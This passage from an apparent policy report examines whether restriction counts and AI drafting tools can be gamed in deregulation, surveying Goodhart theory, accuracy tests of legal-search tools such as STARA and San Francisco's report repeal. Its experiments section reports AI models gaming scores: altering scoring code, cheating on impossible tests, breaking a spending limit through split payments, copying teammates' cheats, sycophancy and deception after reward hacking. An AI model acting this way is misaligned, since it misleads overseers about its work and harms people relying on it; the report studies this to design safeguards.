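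How far benefits can fall depends on which rule is cut. Deleting a rule that repeats a statute loses little, but repealing the only limit on a dangerous dust could lead to deaths. The model also treats the score as fixed, but governments can revise theirs, as Manitoba did by adding a burden test.

The theorem's most alarming result, unlimited loss, therefore doesn't apply to regulation, but most of the reasoning behind the first theorem still does. An office has an incentive to give up something its score omits whenever doing so improves the score.

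### When a proxy cannot be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy hackable if there are two courses of action where the worse one gets the higher score. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and raising the score can never make things worse.

They illustrate this with a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is worth the same, a score that ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A score that counts only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A score of one point per room can also be unhackable when the rooms differ in value, as long as the differences are small enough. It is unhackable if the attic is worth 1, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the score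 is hackable, because the robot gets two points for cleaning the attic and bedroom, worth 2.5 together, and only one for cleaning the kitchen.

Choosing rules to repeal is the same kind of problem, with rules in place of rooms. The five invented rules in the table form ten pairs, and in seven of them the rule with more restrictions is the worse one to repeal. Any one of those seven pairs is enough to make the count hackable.

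Whether any useful proxy could pass the test depends on the available options. Skalse and colleagues proved that if an agent can choose each action with any probability, an unhackable proxy must either rank everything exactly as the true goal does or give everything the same score. Their second result was that for a finite list of options, an unhackable proxy between those extremes always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this second result by adding the condition that, roughly, the options must differ from one another in more than one dimension.

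Five rules allow a finite list of 32 possible combinations of repeals. Even so, confirming that a proxy is unhackable requires knowing how the true goal ranks those combinations, and an agency that knew this would not need a proxy. Even a nearly perfect score can rank combinations wrongly. Suppose a score used the correct net gain for every rule except C, which it treated as zero. Repealing B and E would score −15 and repealing C and D would score −16, although repealing C and D is better by half a million dollars.

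No sensible agency would pick either of those combinations, which suggests that the definition is too strict for practical use. Skalse and colleagues concede that it may be, and write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a looser test, under which hacking occurs only if pursuing the proxy leaves things worse than the agent's starting behavior. For a regulatory agency, the natural starting behavior is to leave the code unchanged. Repealing A would then be wasted effort, while repealing A and B would count as hacking. This is a better test for a deregulation program, although a program that achieved nothing would pass it.

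### Rare, large errors

How hard an office can safely optimize for a proxy depends on the proxy's errors, especially how common very large ones are. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are relatively common. Wealth is heavy-tailed because a few people have thousands of times the average, whereas height is light-tailed because nobody is even twice as tall as average.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat a measure as the sum of the true goal and an error, and ask what happens when someone keeps only the options with the highest scores. If the goal and the error both follow a bell curve, being more selective continues to help, although the measure gradually becomes less informative among the top scorers. If the error has a much heavier tail than the goal, selection helps at first and then does harm, because huge errors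 are more common than huge merits and so usually account for the most extreme scores. In one of their cases, extreme selection gives the same average result as choosing at random.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, reached a similar result for the training of language models. A model can earn an enormous reward while being no more useful than before training if the errors are heavy-tailed. When the errors are light-tailed and unrelated to the true value, the true value can keep rising. Real errors are often related to the true value, which can make matters worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, constructed a case in which the worst options have the largest errors, so extreme selection drives the true value to its minimum. They found that such a relationship does no serious harm when the true value and the error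 both follow bell curves and the true value varies more than the error.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rough guide for heavy-tailed errors. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the limit is about 14 percent. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would require a correlation of 0.99995. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin's correlation of 0.93 can't be used in this calculation because it is between restrictions and words, and neither is the goal.

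The guide suggests that AI could make a familiar proxy more dangerous by supplying many more candidates to choose from. An office that chooses 50 repeals from 100 candidates takes the top half. If an AI tool gives it 5,000 candidates and it still chooses 50, it takes the top 1 percent. The score is as accurate as before, but it needs to be far more accurate to justify such a selective choice.

Whether a restriction count has heavy-tailed errors depends on the code. In the invented example, E accounts for 81 percent of all costs and B for 66 percent of all benefits. If real codes are similarly lopsided, very large errors seem likely, because the number of restrictions in a rule has a practical limit, while the harm it prevents does not. El-Mhamdi and Hoang discuss a comparable situation, in which a few options are terrible and the measure doesn't reflect it. They call that discussion speculative,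 since the goal and the error are then related and most of their theorems don't apply. Their results also describe what happens as selection becomes ever more extreme, but a legal code has a finite number of rules. The theory gives an agency a reason to look for short, ordinary-looking rules that prevent disasters, but not a way to estimate how many there are.

### What the theory suggests for design

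The simplest precaution is to limit the optimization pressure. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model an agent that is rewarded for a high score and penalized for straying from a baseline, which is how it would act with no information about the goal. They prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law: however tightly the information in a proxy is limited, some proxy within that limit beats the baseline at some level of pressure. A crude proxy can therefore be worth using under limited pressure, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that every proxy has such a level, so it doesn't show that a restriction count does.

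This is a reason to doubt Short's claim in The Regulatory Review that regulation counts provide no rational basis for policy. If rules with more restrictions tend to cost more, as in the version of the example where E is the longest rule, a count can be a reasonable guide to a modest cut, although her objection becomes stronger as the target rises.

It is hard to know when to stop cutting rules. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that, under fairly general conditions, the true reward has at most one turning point as pressure increases. If this holds for rule-cutting, an agency could cut in stages and stop when results began to worsen. But El-Mhamdi and Hoang's numerical work suggests that with some kinds of error the goal can rise, fall and then rise again, so the first decline may not be the best place to stop. Cutting in stages also works only if somebody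 measures burden and benefit after each stage, and not just the count. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a paper on AI risk, makes the general point that a proxy needs testing under the pressure it will face in use. A rule count that tracked costs before anyone had a quota may stop tracking them once there is a quota to meet.

Another approach is to protect what the score omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that if the machine holds every omitted attribute constant, any improvement in a suitably designed score is a real improvement. A regulatory version would ban any repeal that loses more in benefits than it saves in costs. Among the five rules, this protects B and D. The agency could then repeal at most A, C and E, which would lower the count by 61 percent and gain $41.5 million. Under this ban, a high target does no damage, but a 25 percent target would still allow the agency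 to repeal A and stop. The ban therefore prevents harm but doesn't ensure that the agency does anything useful.

The floor also requires the agency to know each rule's benefits, and an agency that knew those could choose repeals without a count. A cruder floor would only require staff to know what each rule is for. For instance, the agency could keep any rule meant to prevent deaths until someone has examined it individually. This would protect some bad rules along with the good ones.

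Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's other remedy is to keep revising the score. At each stage, the person rewards the attributes where improvement currently matters most, then looks at the result and chooses again. They prove that this leads to steady improvement if the machine sacrifices nothing needlessly and changes the world slowly enough for people to react. An AI tool that drafts a thousand repeals a week could easily break the second condition, but an agency could restore it by limiting how many repeals take effect between reviews.

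Weights address a different weakness, that a count treats a trivial duty and an expensive one alike. Suppose staff give each of E's restrictions 100 points because they are costly, and every other restriction one point, for a total of 1,990 points. Repealing E alone then meets a 25 percent target, and repealing A alone no longer does. But repealing A and B together still meets it, at a loss of $55 million, because the weights reflect only costs.

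Using several measures at once has a similar limit, because averaging can't correct an omission that they all share. Suppose the agency must cut restrictions by 25 percent and costs by 50 percent. Repealing B and E meets both targets but loses $15 million, because neither measure includes benefits. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest that combining measures might make a proxy more robust by averaging out their errors, but they leave this for future work.

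A weighted score is a proxy too. Someone has to assign the weights, and an official who would rather repeal A than fight over E could raise A's weight from one point to four. A would then be worth 1,600 points, more than E, and repealing it would again meet the target. Anyone can rerun a count of "musts", but proving that a weight should be one rather than four is much harder. A weighted score may therefore be more accurate than a count at first but easier to manipulate later.

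The objection means that a better formula can't replace checking individual repeals, but some proxies can still be better than others. A score that includes benefits, even roughly, would give an agency less reason to repeal B, and a weight set by people who get no credit for meeting the target would be harder to manipulate.

Why a government wants the number also matters. Renda (2022), of the Centre for European Policy Studies, reviewed regulatory budgets and offsetting rules in nine countries and concluded that they are no panacea but can improve how administrations behave. Renda argues that their main value has come from making officials more aware of what regulation costs and giving them a reason to review old rules, more than from the cost reductions themselves. A government could get much of this benefit from a modest target, without pressing its agencies for the largest reduction they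 can report.

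## Experiments: what AI models do when the score is not the goal

The theorems show that pursuing a proxy can do harm under certain assumptions, while experiments measure how often AI models exploit one. Most of these experiments use coding tasks because software can check the answers. No published experiment appears to have asked a model to reduce a count of legal requirements, so the results are only indirect evidence about regulation.

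A score can affect what a model writes through its training or its instructions. It can also affect which output people use, if they generate many without mentioning the score and keep the one that scores best. For example, an agency could ask for fifty drafts of a chapter and publish the one with the fewest restrictions.

### Training on the score

Most early examples of specification gaming came from training. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) collected about 60 of them in *Specification gaming*. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one, and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. The arm flipped the red block over instead of stacking it. In another, a program playing a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled the same targets and never finished the race. Krakovna and colleagues warned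 that a better learning algorithm may find a loophole that a worse one misses, so a reward that works for one system can fail for its successor.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured how far a proxy can be optimized before it stops tracking the real goal. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, the researchers used a large reward model in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models on those labels to serve as proxies. Finally, they optimized a language model for a proxy's score and checked the results against the large model.

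The score from the large model rose at first, then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Proxies trained on more comparisons stayed closer to the large model's scores. A larger language model gained less from optimization against the proxy than a smaller one, but the gap between its two scores was about the same.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same curve for methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Such training can exploit answer length, but correcting for length did not remove the overoptimization. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much data a given amount of optimization pressure requires. In their model, the achievable improvement grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so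 going from a thousand comparisons to a million would raise it by only about 41 percent. More data can't improve a restriction count at all, because its formula is fixed.

*Science Out of Its Ivory Tower* (2024) describes an experiment closer to regulatory drafting, in which researchers trained a model to rewrite research abstracts for general readers. When they rewarded the model for scoring well on a standard readability index, training was unstable and often produced text that seemed more accessible but still contained many technical terms. They then changed the reward to encourage easier words, not just shorter sentences. A model trained to minimize "musts" could similarly produce regulations that look simpler but are just as hard to follow.

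Habits that models learn in training can also appear in unrelated tasks. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning (training by reward). Developers had used it mainly to improve the models' reasoning, with data that included math and coding problems. In tests in eight new settings, gaming was between 32 and 170 percent more common after the training. The average increase was 301 percent in coding settings and 43 percent in the others, so the habit carried over much more weakly to work other than coding.

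Anthropic found that models that learned to reward hack in training also became much more likely to deceive people and sabotage safety research, according to *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), an overview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Further training on human feedback removed this behavior from casual chats but not from complex tasks. Telling the model during training that reward hacking was acceptable worked better, apparently because the model was then following instructions when it hacked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues cite *School of Reward Hacks* (2025) as further evidence that training on some hacks can lead to worse behavior, although they consider its tasks unrealistic.

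A government that licenses a general-purpose model also gets the habits the model learned in its developer's training, even if nobody trained it on a count. A vendor could cheaply train it on one, since software can score every draft by searching for five words. That would put the most direct pressure on the model to lower the count. An agency would need to ask whether the vendor had done this, because the finished tool might look the same either way.

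### Stating the score in the instructions

An AI model can work toward a target without special training. Many experiments give an already trained model a task and tell it how someone will judge the result.

METR, an organization that tests AI models, saw OpenAI's o3 model alter scoring code and copy stored answers instead of doing the work. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports such behavior in 0.7 percent of runs on one set of tasks and more than 43 times as often on another, where the model could see the entire scoring function. METR notes that the second set may also have been harder. The comparison still matters for deregulation because a restriction count is about as visible as a scoring function can be.

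The model often seemed to know that it was breaking the rules. After the model made one such plan, METR asked it ten times whether the plan matched the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. People taking the same tests had a financial incentive to score well, but METR knew of only one who had cheated in a similar way. People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and a few used them.

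To measure cheating more cleanly, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench*, a set of programming tasks that are impossible to pass honestly. They changed tests to contradict the written instructions, told the models to follow the instructions, and counted every pass as cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 76 percent of the tasks in one version involving large software projects, but on 2.9 percent in a version with short, self-contained problems.

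Telling models not to cheat has had mixed results. METR added "Please do not cheat" to a task in which o3 had reward hacked in 80 percent of runs, and the rate stayed at 80 percent. When METR instead asked o3 to use only methods the designer would have intended, the rate was 95 percent, though with 20 runs per wording that is a difference of three runs. In one version of Zhong and colleagues' experiment, a prompt telling GPT-5 to stop and explain if it found a flawed test cut its cheating rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. In the software projects, giving models the option to flag a task for a person reduced GPT-5's rate from 54 to 9 percent but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

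These results suggest that a model needs an acceptable way to fail. For example, a regulatory tool told to cut a chapter by 25 percent could be allowed to report that it found only 8 percent worth cutting. Zhong and colleagues also found that hiding the tests from the models reduced successful cheating to almost nothing, although the models then did worse on ordinary tasks.

Quotas can produce the same behavior outside programming. In one of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, a model records sales on the last day of the quarter, and its valid sales fall short of its quota. It can reach the quota by logging a colleague's sale or one with too large a discount. This was among the settings with the most gaming. Explicitly forbidding the invalid entries brought the rate close to zero, but in practice an official would have to know which tricks to forbid.

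*EAIR* (2026) tested groups of customer-service agents that could pay compensation to customers, subject to a $40 limit for the quarter. An agent is an AI system that takes actions as well as writing text. The agents met their service target 7.3 percent of the time under both mild and strong performance pressure. They broke the limit in 48 of 60 runs, 47 of them through several payments that were each within an individual agent's authority. Such payments broke the limit in 21 of 30 runs under mild pressure and 26 of 30 under strong pressure, a difference that could be due to chance. Deregulation could go wrong in the same way if ten reviewers each remove a safeguard that would be expendable on its own.

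In real offices, reviewers also see one another's work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, again using programming tasks with a faulty test. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. In one experiment, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

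Rejecting the cheat only partly solved the problem. An AI reviewer approved just 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw one of these cheats still cheated. A warning from an honest teammate worked much better if the earlier cheat had not been marked as accepted. Among warned agents, 20 percent cheated when the earlier cheat had no label, compared with 82 percent when it was marked as accepted.

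Models differed a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs in which it saw an accepted cheat. Cheating also didn't always carry over to new work. In networks of 256 agents, it spread between neighbors on the first problem, but every agent followed the rule on the second. The most relevant result for an agency is that models can treat past work as an instruction. If an official gives a tool last year's approved repeals as examples, and some only reworded duties to lower the count, the tool may propose more rewordings like them.

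### Choosing the outputs that score best

Selection can exploit a proxy even if the model producing the drafts has no interest in the score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* also tested this by generating n answers and keeping the one the proxy rated highest. True quality followed the formula

R = d(α − βd)

where R is the improvement over an ordinary answer, d measures how far selection has moved the answers from the model's usual output, and α and β depend on the proxy. The improvement peaks at d = α/2β and disappears at twice that distance. The researchers chose the formula using up to 1,000 answers, then tested it with as many as 60,000.

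Suppose that true quality peaks when someone picks the highest-scoring of 10 drafts. By this formula, picking the highest-scoring of about 740 would be no better than picking a draft at random. The numbers for a legal text could be very different, and true quality might not fall at all if the proxy is good enough. But an agency that paid for more drafts to get a better result could end up with a worse one.

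*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found the same rise and fall with ordinary selection. When it subtracted points from answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, results kept improving as the number of candidates grew. An agency could similarly have a lawyer review unusual edits, however much they lower the count.

*Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) describes what happened when people used AI to meet a target. A university course gave 18 pairs of students a week to build an application with AI agents. The application had to contain at least 100,000 lines of code, and the assignment was worth 30 percent of the grade.

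All three teams that reached the target had added generated code that their applications never used. In one project, only 742 of 137,733 lines did any work. The student had asked how to get to 100,000, and the agent proposed a script to generate the rest. Another team's agent warned that numbered filler files would be "artificial inflation to deceive the academic metric". The team added them anyway, although its project would have passed 100,000 lines without them.

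Fifteen teams missed the target, and the researchers found no filler in their projects. So a quota doesn't make everyone cheat, even when cheating takes one prompt. But the three teams with filler would have looked the most productive to anyone who saw only the line counts. A department that ranks its offices by restrictions removed could make the same mistake.

The students had a tight deadline and little supervision, and extra lines of code that nobody runs do little harm, whereas a civil servant has to publish a repeal and defend it. Still, the students' situation is closer to a government quota than most laboratory work is, because the people had the incentive and the AI made it easy to act on. The same thing could happen in any regulatory program with a numerical target, whatever instructions its software is given.

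### Editing text and code to a target

In a few experiments, models do work similar to a regulatory editor's. The closest, *Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026), uses computer code. Coding agents were given a limit on the complexity of each function, a self-contained piece of a program. Complexity here is the number of separate paths through a function, so every "if" adds to it. After each change, the agents received a list of functions over the limit. A comparison group received reminders without the measurements.

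In response, the share of complexity found in overly complex functions on one set of tasks fell from 70 percent to about zero for GPT-6 Luna, and from 43 percent to about zero for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. An agent can meet such a limit by splitting one complicated function into several, which leaves the program just as complicated. To check for this, the researchers merged each function that the program used only once back into the code that called it. For three of the four models, only 8 to 18 percent of the improvement remained.

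That test may be too harsh, since dividing a long function can make it easier to understand. The total number of branches also fell by 14 to 21 percent for those models, so the programs did become somewhat simpler, though much less so than the score suggested. Chapados and colleagues detected no clear effect on whether the code worked, although one analysis pointed to a small loss. If a government limited the number of restrictions per section, its drafters could meet the limit by dividing sections.

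Word limits create a more basic problem because models are poor at counting their own words. *LIFEBench* (2025) found that models tended to write too much when the limit was short and too little when it was long, and did worst at summarizing. An agency should count the words with ordinary software instead of trusting the model's total.

Limiting the length of a summary can make it more or less accurate. *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models* (2026) found that a length limit reduced the rate of unfaithful content from 9.0 to 5.6 percent for one version of Llama but raised it from 15.7 to 18.2 percent for Jais-70B. A short summary has less room for both false statements and exceptions, so every sentence can be accurate even when the summary omits an exception that a small business needs.

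*Governance Decay* (2026) shows what such an omission can do. Software for AI agents often summarizes a long conversation to save space. With the full text available, the agents never broke a rule they had been given. After one round of summarizing, they broke it in 30 percent of cases. Among the summaries that a separate model checked, agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary had kept it and in 38 percent of the 315 cases where the summary had dropped it. Nobody had asked for fewer rules, and whoever relied on the summary had no way to know what was missing.

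Models can also damage text when they have no target for length. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) tested 19 models on long editing jobs in 52 fields. Even the best corrupted an average of 25 percent of a document's content after 20 rounds of edits. An AI tool that drops an exemption may therefore have made an ordinary mistake. Showing that the target caused the error would require a comparison with edits made without one.

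Mistakes like these are hard to detect automatically in legal text. *LexFlip* (Baral, 2026) made 373 small changes to sentences from two Quebec statutes, such as replacing "must" with "may". The changes barely lowered the scores on seven standard measures of similarity. On one measure, the altered sentences averaged 0.982, where an identical sentence scores 1 and an unrelated one scores 0.193. A language model acting as judge did better but still gave the altered sentences 6.69 out of 10. It gave a higher score, 8.02, to sentences in which "may" became "must", although that change creates a duty where there was none.

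Baral also reanalyzed ratings of 297 insurance clauses that GPT-4 had simplified. The most common error was leaving something out. The change in length correlated at 0.64 with the ratings of five law students, compared with 0.48 for the best similarity measure. This is some evidence that cutting words from legal text tends to lose meaning, though the students disagreed widely.

A model may also favor repeal because the person using it does, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that every model tested gave more considerations for a user's position than against it, with no significant trend since 2024. Earlier work reviewed in *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) found that larger models repeated a user's preferred answer more often. An official who writes "this rule looks outdated, please assess it" has already suggested the answer.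 A default toward deletion, as in the federal tool, could have a similar effect. Both effects can occur even if the model is not given a numerical target.

### What carries over to regulatory review

The cheating rates in these experiments can't be applied directly to deregulation. Vaid and Zhong and colleagues set tasks that could not be completed honestly, so a model could only fail or cheat. A state code usually contains some obsolete rules, and a tool can lower the count honestly by finding them. As those rules run out, the tool's situation becomes more like the experiments. An office that has cut 20 percent of its rules toward a 25 percent target may be in much the same position as the sales model on the last day of the quarter.

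A coding agent can sometimes rewrite the test that grades it, but a tool that only drafts repeals can't change how the state counts restrictions. The tool's drafts also have to go through the usual repeal procedure, which gives people a chance to catch mistakes.

Gaming is harder to detect in regulation than in code. A programmer can run hidden tests to see whether shortened code still works, but nobody can run such a test before repealing a regulation. The harm may appear years later as an injury or a dispute, and people may never connect it to the edit. Researchers can also define cheating exactly when they give a model an impossible task, whereas replacing "This must include" with "Include" may be a trick to lower a count or just good plain English. It is a trick if the agency claims that the edit reduced anyone's burden.

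The experiments support some precautions more firmly than they support any prediction. Several models cheated less when they were allowed to report failure, and also when they faced checks they could not see. Vaid's results also suggest removing cosmetic cuts from the examples a tool works from, rather than only marking them as rejected. These steps take little effort, and an agency can adopt them without knowing how often its own tool would misbehave.

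### An experiment that would settle the matter

*AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) lists several public and commercial tools for simplifying law and calls for systematic tests of how well AI interprets statutes and regulations. Such tests would show whether a model understands the text, but not whether a target changes how the model uses that understanding. To test that, researchers would need to vary the target and keep everything else the same.

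They could start with 200 sections of real regulations. Before any model saw them, lawyers would list each section's duties, exemptions and explanations, and note which duties a statute requires. The same model would then edit every section under each of these instructions:

| Version | Instruction |
|---|---|
| No target | Make the section easier to comply with, and keep its protections |
| Count mentioned | The same, adding that the agency reports restrictions removed |
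| Restriction target | The same, adding that restrictions must fall by 25 percent |
| Word target | The same, adding that words must fall by 25 percent |
| Target with an exit | The restriction target, with permission to report that no good cut exists |

The first version would show how many errors the model makes without a target. The second and third versions separate a known incentive from a direct order. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction in 40 workplace scenarios.

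To test selection, the researchers would generate 100 drafts of each section under the first instruction and compare a random draft with the one containing the fewest restrictions. To test training, they would reward a small open model for lowering the count and examine its edits at several stages of training. Civil servants could edit some of the same sections under the first and third instructions, which would show whether the target affects people as much as software.

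*JUDGEBERT* (2025) defines preserving legal meaning partly as keeping the law's details and exceptions. But Baral's reanalysis shows how much people can disagree when they rate this from one to ten. Specific questions such as "Does a closed mine still have to file?" would work better. Lawyers would answer them for each draft without knowing which instruction had produced it. People from small businesses would also use each draft to fill in a form, while the researchers recorded their time and mistakes. The form exercise would catch edits that delete a useful explanation.

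The study would mainly measure what share of the removed restrictions had relieved somebody of a duty and what share of sections had lost an exemption or protection. With 200 sections in each version, it would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 20 percent in the share of sections that lost an exemption. Detecting smaller effects would require more sections.

If the targets produced larger cuts with no more losses than the first instruction, defenders of counting would have good evidence that a number simply makes the tool more thorough. If most of the extra cuts reduced nobody's burden, or losses rose sharply, the concern about specification gaming would apply to legal text directly, not just by analogy. The result could depend on the size of the target, so the researchers should repeat the test at 10 and 50 percent. A model may behave well at 10 percent because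 it still has obsolete text to remove, and the higher target would show what it does when that text is gone.

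## Accuracy tests: can AI models find and classify legal requirements?

An AI tool can miscount legal requirements, for instance by missing a duty phrased without "must" or by treating an expired rule as still in force. Even an accurate count can be used to pursue the wrong objective. Suppose an agency asks for a list of every report its staff have to write, gets a complete one, and cancels the longest reports to save the most pages. People who relied on those reports would lose them even though the list was accurate.

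Accuracy tests measure only miscounting. Researchers compare a tool's answers with an answer key prepared by people. A perfect score would mean that an agency can use the tool to find out what its law contains, but it would not show which requirements to repeal. Miscounting still matters, because an agency with an unreliable inventory will choose badly from it whatever its objective.

### Finding every provision of one kind

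The Statutory Research Assistant (STARA) comes from Stanford's RegLab, whose work contributed to New York's "regulatory reset". *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) explains how it works. A user describes the kind of provision they want. Software splits the legal code into chunks of about 1,000 words and attaches the headings, definitions and introductory phrases needed to understand each one. A keyword filter narrows the search to a few thousand candidates. A language model then reads each candidate and decides whether it fits the description. The tests used Llama 3.3, an open model from late 2024.

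Surani and colleagues tested STARA on the US Code (33 million words) and on San Francisco's municipal code and resolutions (16 million). Recall is the share of relevant provisions that a tool finds, and precision is the share of its results that are relevant.

| Task | Already on earlier lists | Newly found | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports owed to Congress (sections) | 1,449 | 5,365 | 96% | 99.5% |
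| Federal crimes (sections) | 1,469 | 514 | 98% | 99.8% |
| San Francisco commissions | 111 | 33 | 94% | 100% |

These scores are very good but somewhat uncertain. Each precision figure comes from 50 results that the researchers checked by hand, so 94 percent means 47 were correct, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 84 to 98 percent. The recall figures depend on earlier lists, some of which people had compiled with keyword searches. Surani and colleagues acknowledge that both a list and STARA's own keyword filter could have missed an oddly worded provision. But people miss provisions too. Two city employees who spent about two hours searching part of San Francisco's code found 60 and 86 percent of the known commissions in it. STARA searched the whole code in 20 minutes, and the computing cost about 86 cents.

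Describing a provision was harder than finding it. For a sample of federal crimes, the researchers checked whether STARA had correctly extracted the prohibited act, its severity and the penalty. It got all three right 76 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent when the model was given only the raw text and basic instructions. Officials need these details to decide whether to repeal a provision.

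The totals also depend on whether sections or individual requirements are counted. The paper reports 6,814 sections that require reports to Congress, while Stanford RegLab's *STARA Datasets* lists 10,954 requirements, probably because one section can require several reports. STARA also doesn't merge duplicates. An early version of the paper gave 2,305 federal crimes instead of 1,983 because of a mistake in removing duplicates.

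### From a list to a repeal in San Francisco

San Francisco used STARA to find every report that city law requires departments to write. It found 528, up from roughly 177 in 2000, according to the San Francisco City Attorney's *City Attorney introduces legislation to modernize municipal code with technology* (2025). Of these, 488 were open to amendment. The rest were mostly in the city charter, tied to ballot measures or already under revision. Surani and colleagues had tested STARA in San Francisco on commissions, not reports, so their scores don't show how complete this list was.

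STARA only produced the list. According to Stanford RegLab (2025), the city attorney then led a consultation with departments, which resulted in a proposal to delete 140 reports, change 34 and keep the other 64 percent as they were. One of the 140 was a report due every two years on zones for newspaper racks, all of which had been removed by 2025. The public works department knew the racks were gone, but a model couldn't have determined that from the code alone. But departments also have to write these reports, which gives them a reason to call one unnecessary.

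The resulting ordinance ran to 362 pages. In June 2026 the clerk of the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, complained that the official summary left out some changes and that she and a colleague sometimes could not work out what the text altered. Mission Local (2026) reports that one supervisor, Myrna Melgar, resorted to running the ordinance through Anthropic's Claude. Melgar agreed with most of the ordinance but asked whether the city should stop tracking pay equity between women and men. The board postponed the vote by two weeks.

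In that time, supervisors restored reports on domestic violence data, sexual harassment and help for small businesses. The ordinance then passed 7 to 4 (Mission Local, 2026). It still reduced the audit of the city's surveillance technology from once a year to once every five years. Its sponsor, Rafael Mandelman, argued that nobody reads many of these reports and that staff who skip a pointless one are technically breaking the law. Shamann Walton, who opposed it, told the board that everyone but the public had been given a chance to weigh in, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

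The reported objections were about which reports mattered and how the board was deciding, and STARA's accuracy did not affect either. The surveillance audit is a reporting duty, but whether one every five years is enough is a political question. The city also used STARA to list its commissions for a streamlining task force, and that led to a similar fight. The board set aside the task force's first report after critics said it overreached, and supervisors later voted 6 to 4 to cut 43 commissions, SFist (2026) reports.

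### When the answer key is wrong

*AI for Statutory Simplification* introduced a harder test in 2025, covering unemployment insurance law in all fifty states. One question is whether a state may recover overpaid food stamps from someone's unemployment payments. The answer key comes from a survey that takes US Department of Labor attorneys over six months. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested STARA and two commercial tools on 1,647 yes-or-no questions. STARA got 83 percent right, Lexis+ AI 64 percent and Westlaw AI 58 percent. Answering "yes" every time would have scored 50 percent. Vendors may well have updated the tools since the paper appeared in March 2026.

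The researchers then checked all 181 cases in which STARA's answer was "yes" and the key's was "no". In 135 of them, STARA was right and the attorneys had missed a provision. Correcting the key raised STARA's accuracy to 92 percent. That figure isn't comparable to the commercial tools' scores, because the researchers, some of whom had built STARA, did not recheck all of those tools' errors. In the sample they rechecked, only 5 of Westlaw AI's 47 apparent false positives were correct.

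Many of STARA's 44 reasoning errors involved expired provisions that were still printed in the code, such as a Michigan benefit formula for claims from before October 2000. This was partly because the questions didn't say whether an expired provision should count. Such errors matter more in a cleanup of obsolete rules than in most legal research, because the main task in a cleanup is to tell which provisions are still in force. STARA also missed 69 provisions, often because its keyword filter had discarded text with unusual phrasing. In other cases, the state had set the rule in a regulation or policy, and STARA had searched only statutes.

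Disagreement with an answer key can also mean that the question has no clear answer. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared 13 models with three doctoral students on texts from 14 political science papers. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with one another, and both groups had difficulty with the same texts. Clearer coding instructions reduced disagreement among the students and the more capable models. The study did not use legal texts, but the same problem arose when British Columbia and Manitoba counted an identical form differently. A written counting guide may improve a government's figures more than a better model would.

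### Duties that a word search misses

*EURO-5K* (Koniaris, Kotronis and colleagues, 2026) tested how well software can pick out sentences in European Union law that impose a duty to report to an authority. The test set had 263 such sentences and 525 that impose no such duty, some of them deliberately similar to the ones that do.

| Method | Duties found (of 263) | False alarms (of 525) |
|---|---|---|
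| Search for words such as "shall" together with "submit" or "report" | 60 | 6 |
| Small language model shown five examples | 246 | 137 |
| The same size of model, trained on labeled sentences | 241 | 37 |

The word search was usually right when it flagged something, but it missed more than three-quarters of the duties. The language models were versions of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, which was small even when they came out in 2024, so current models may do much better. The human reviewers who helped label the data had an agreement score of only 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which limits how much we can conclude from any model's score.

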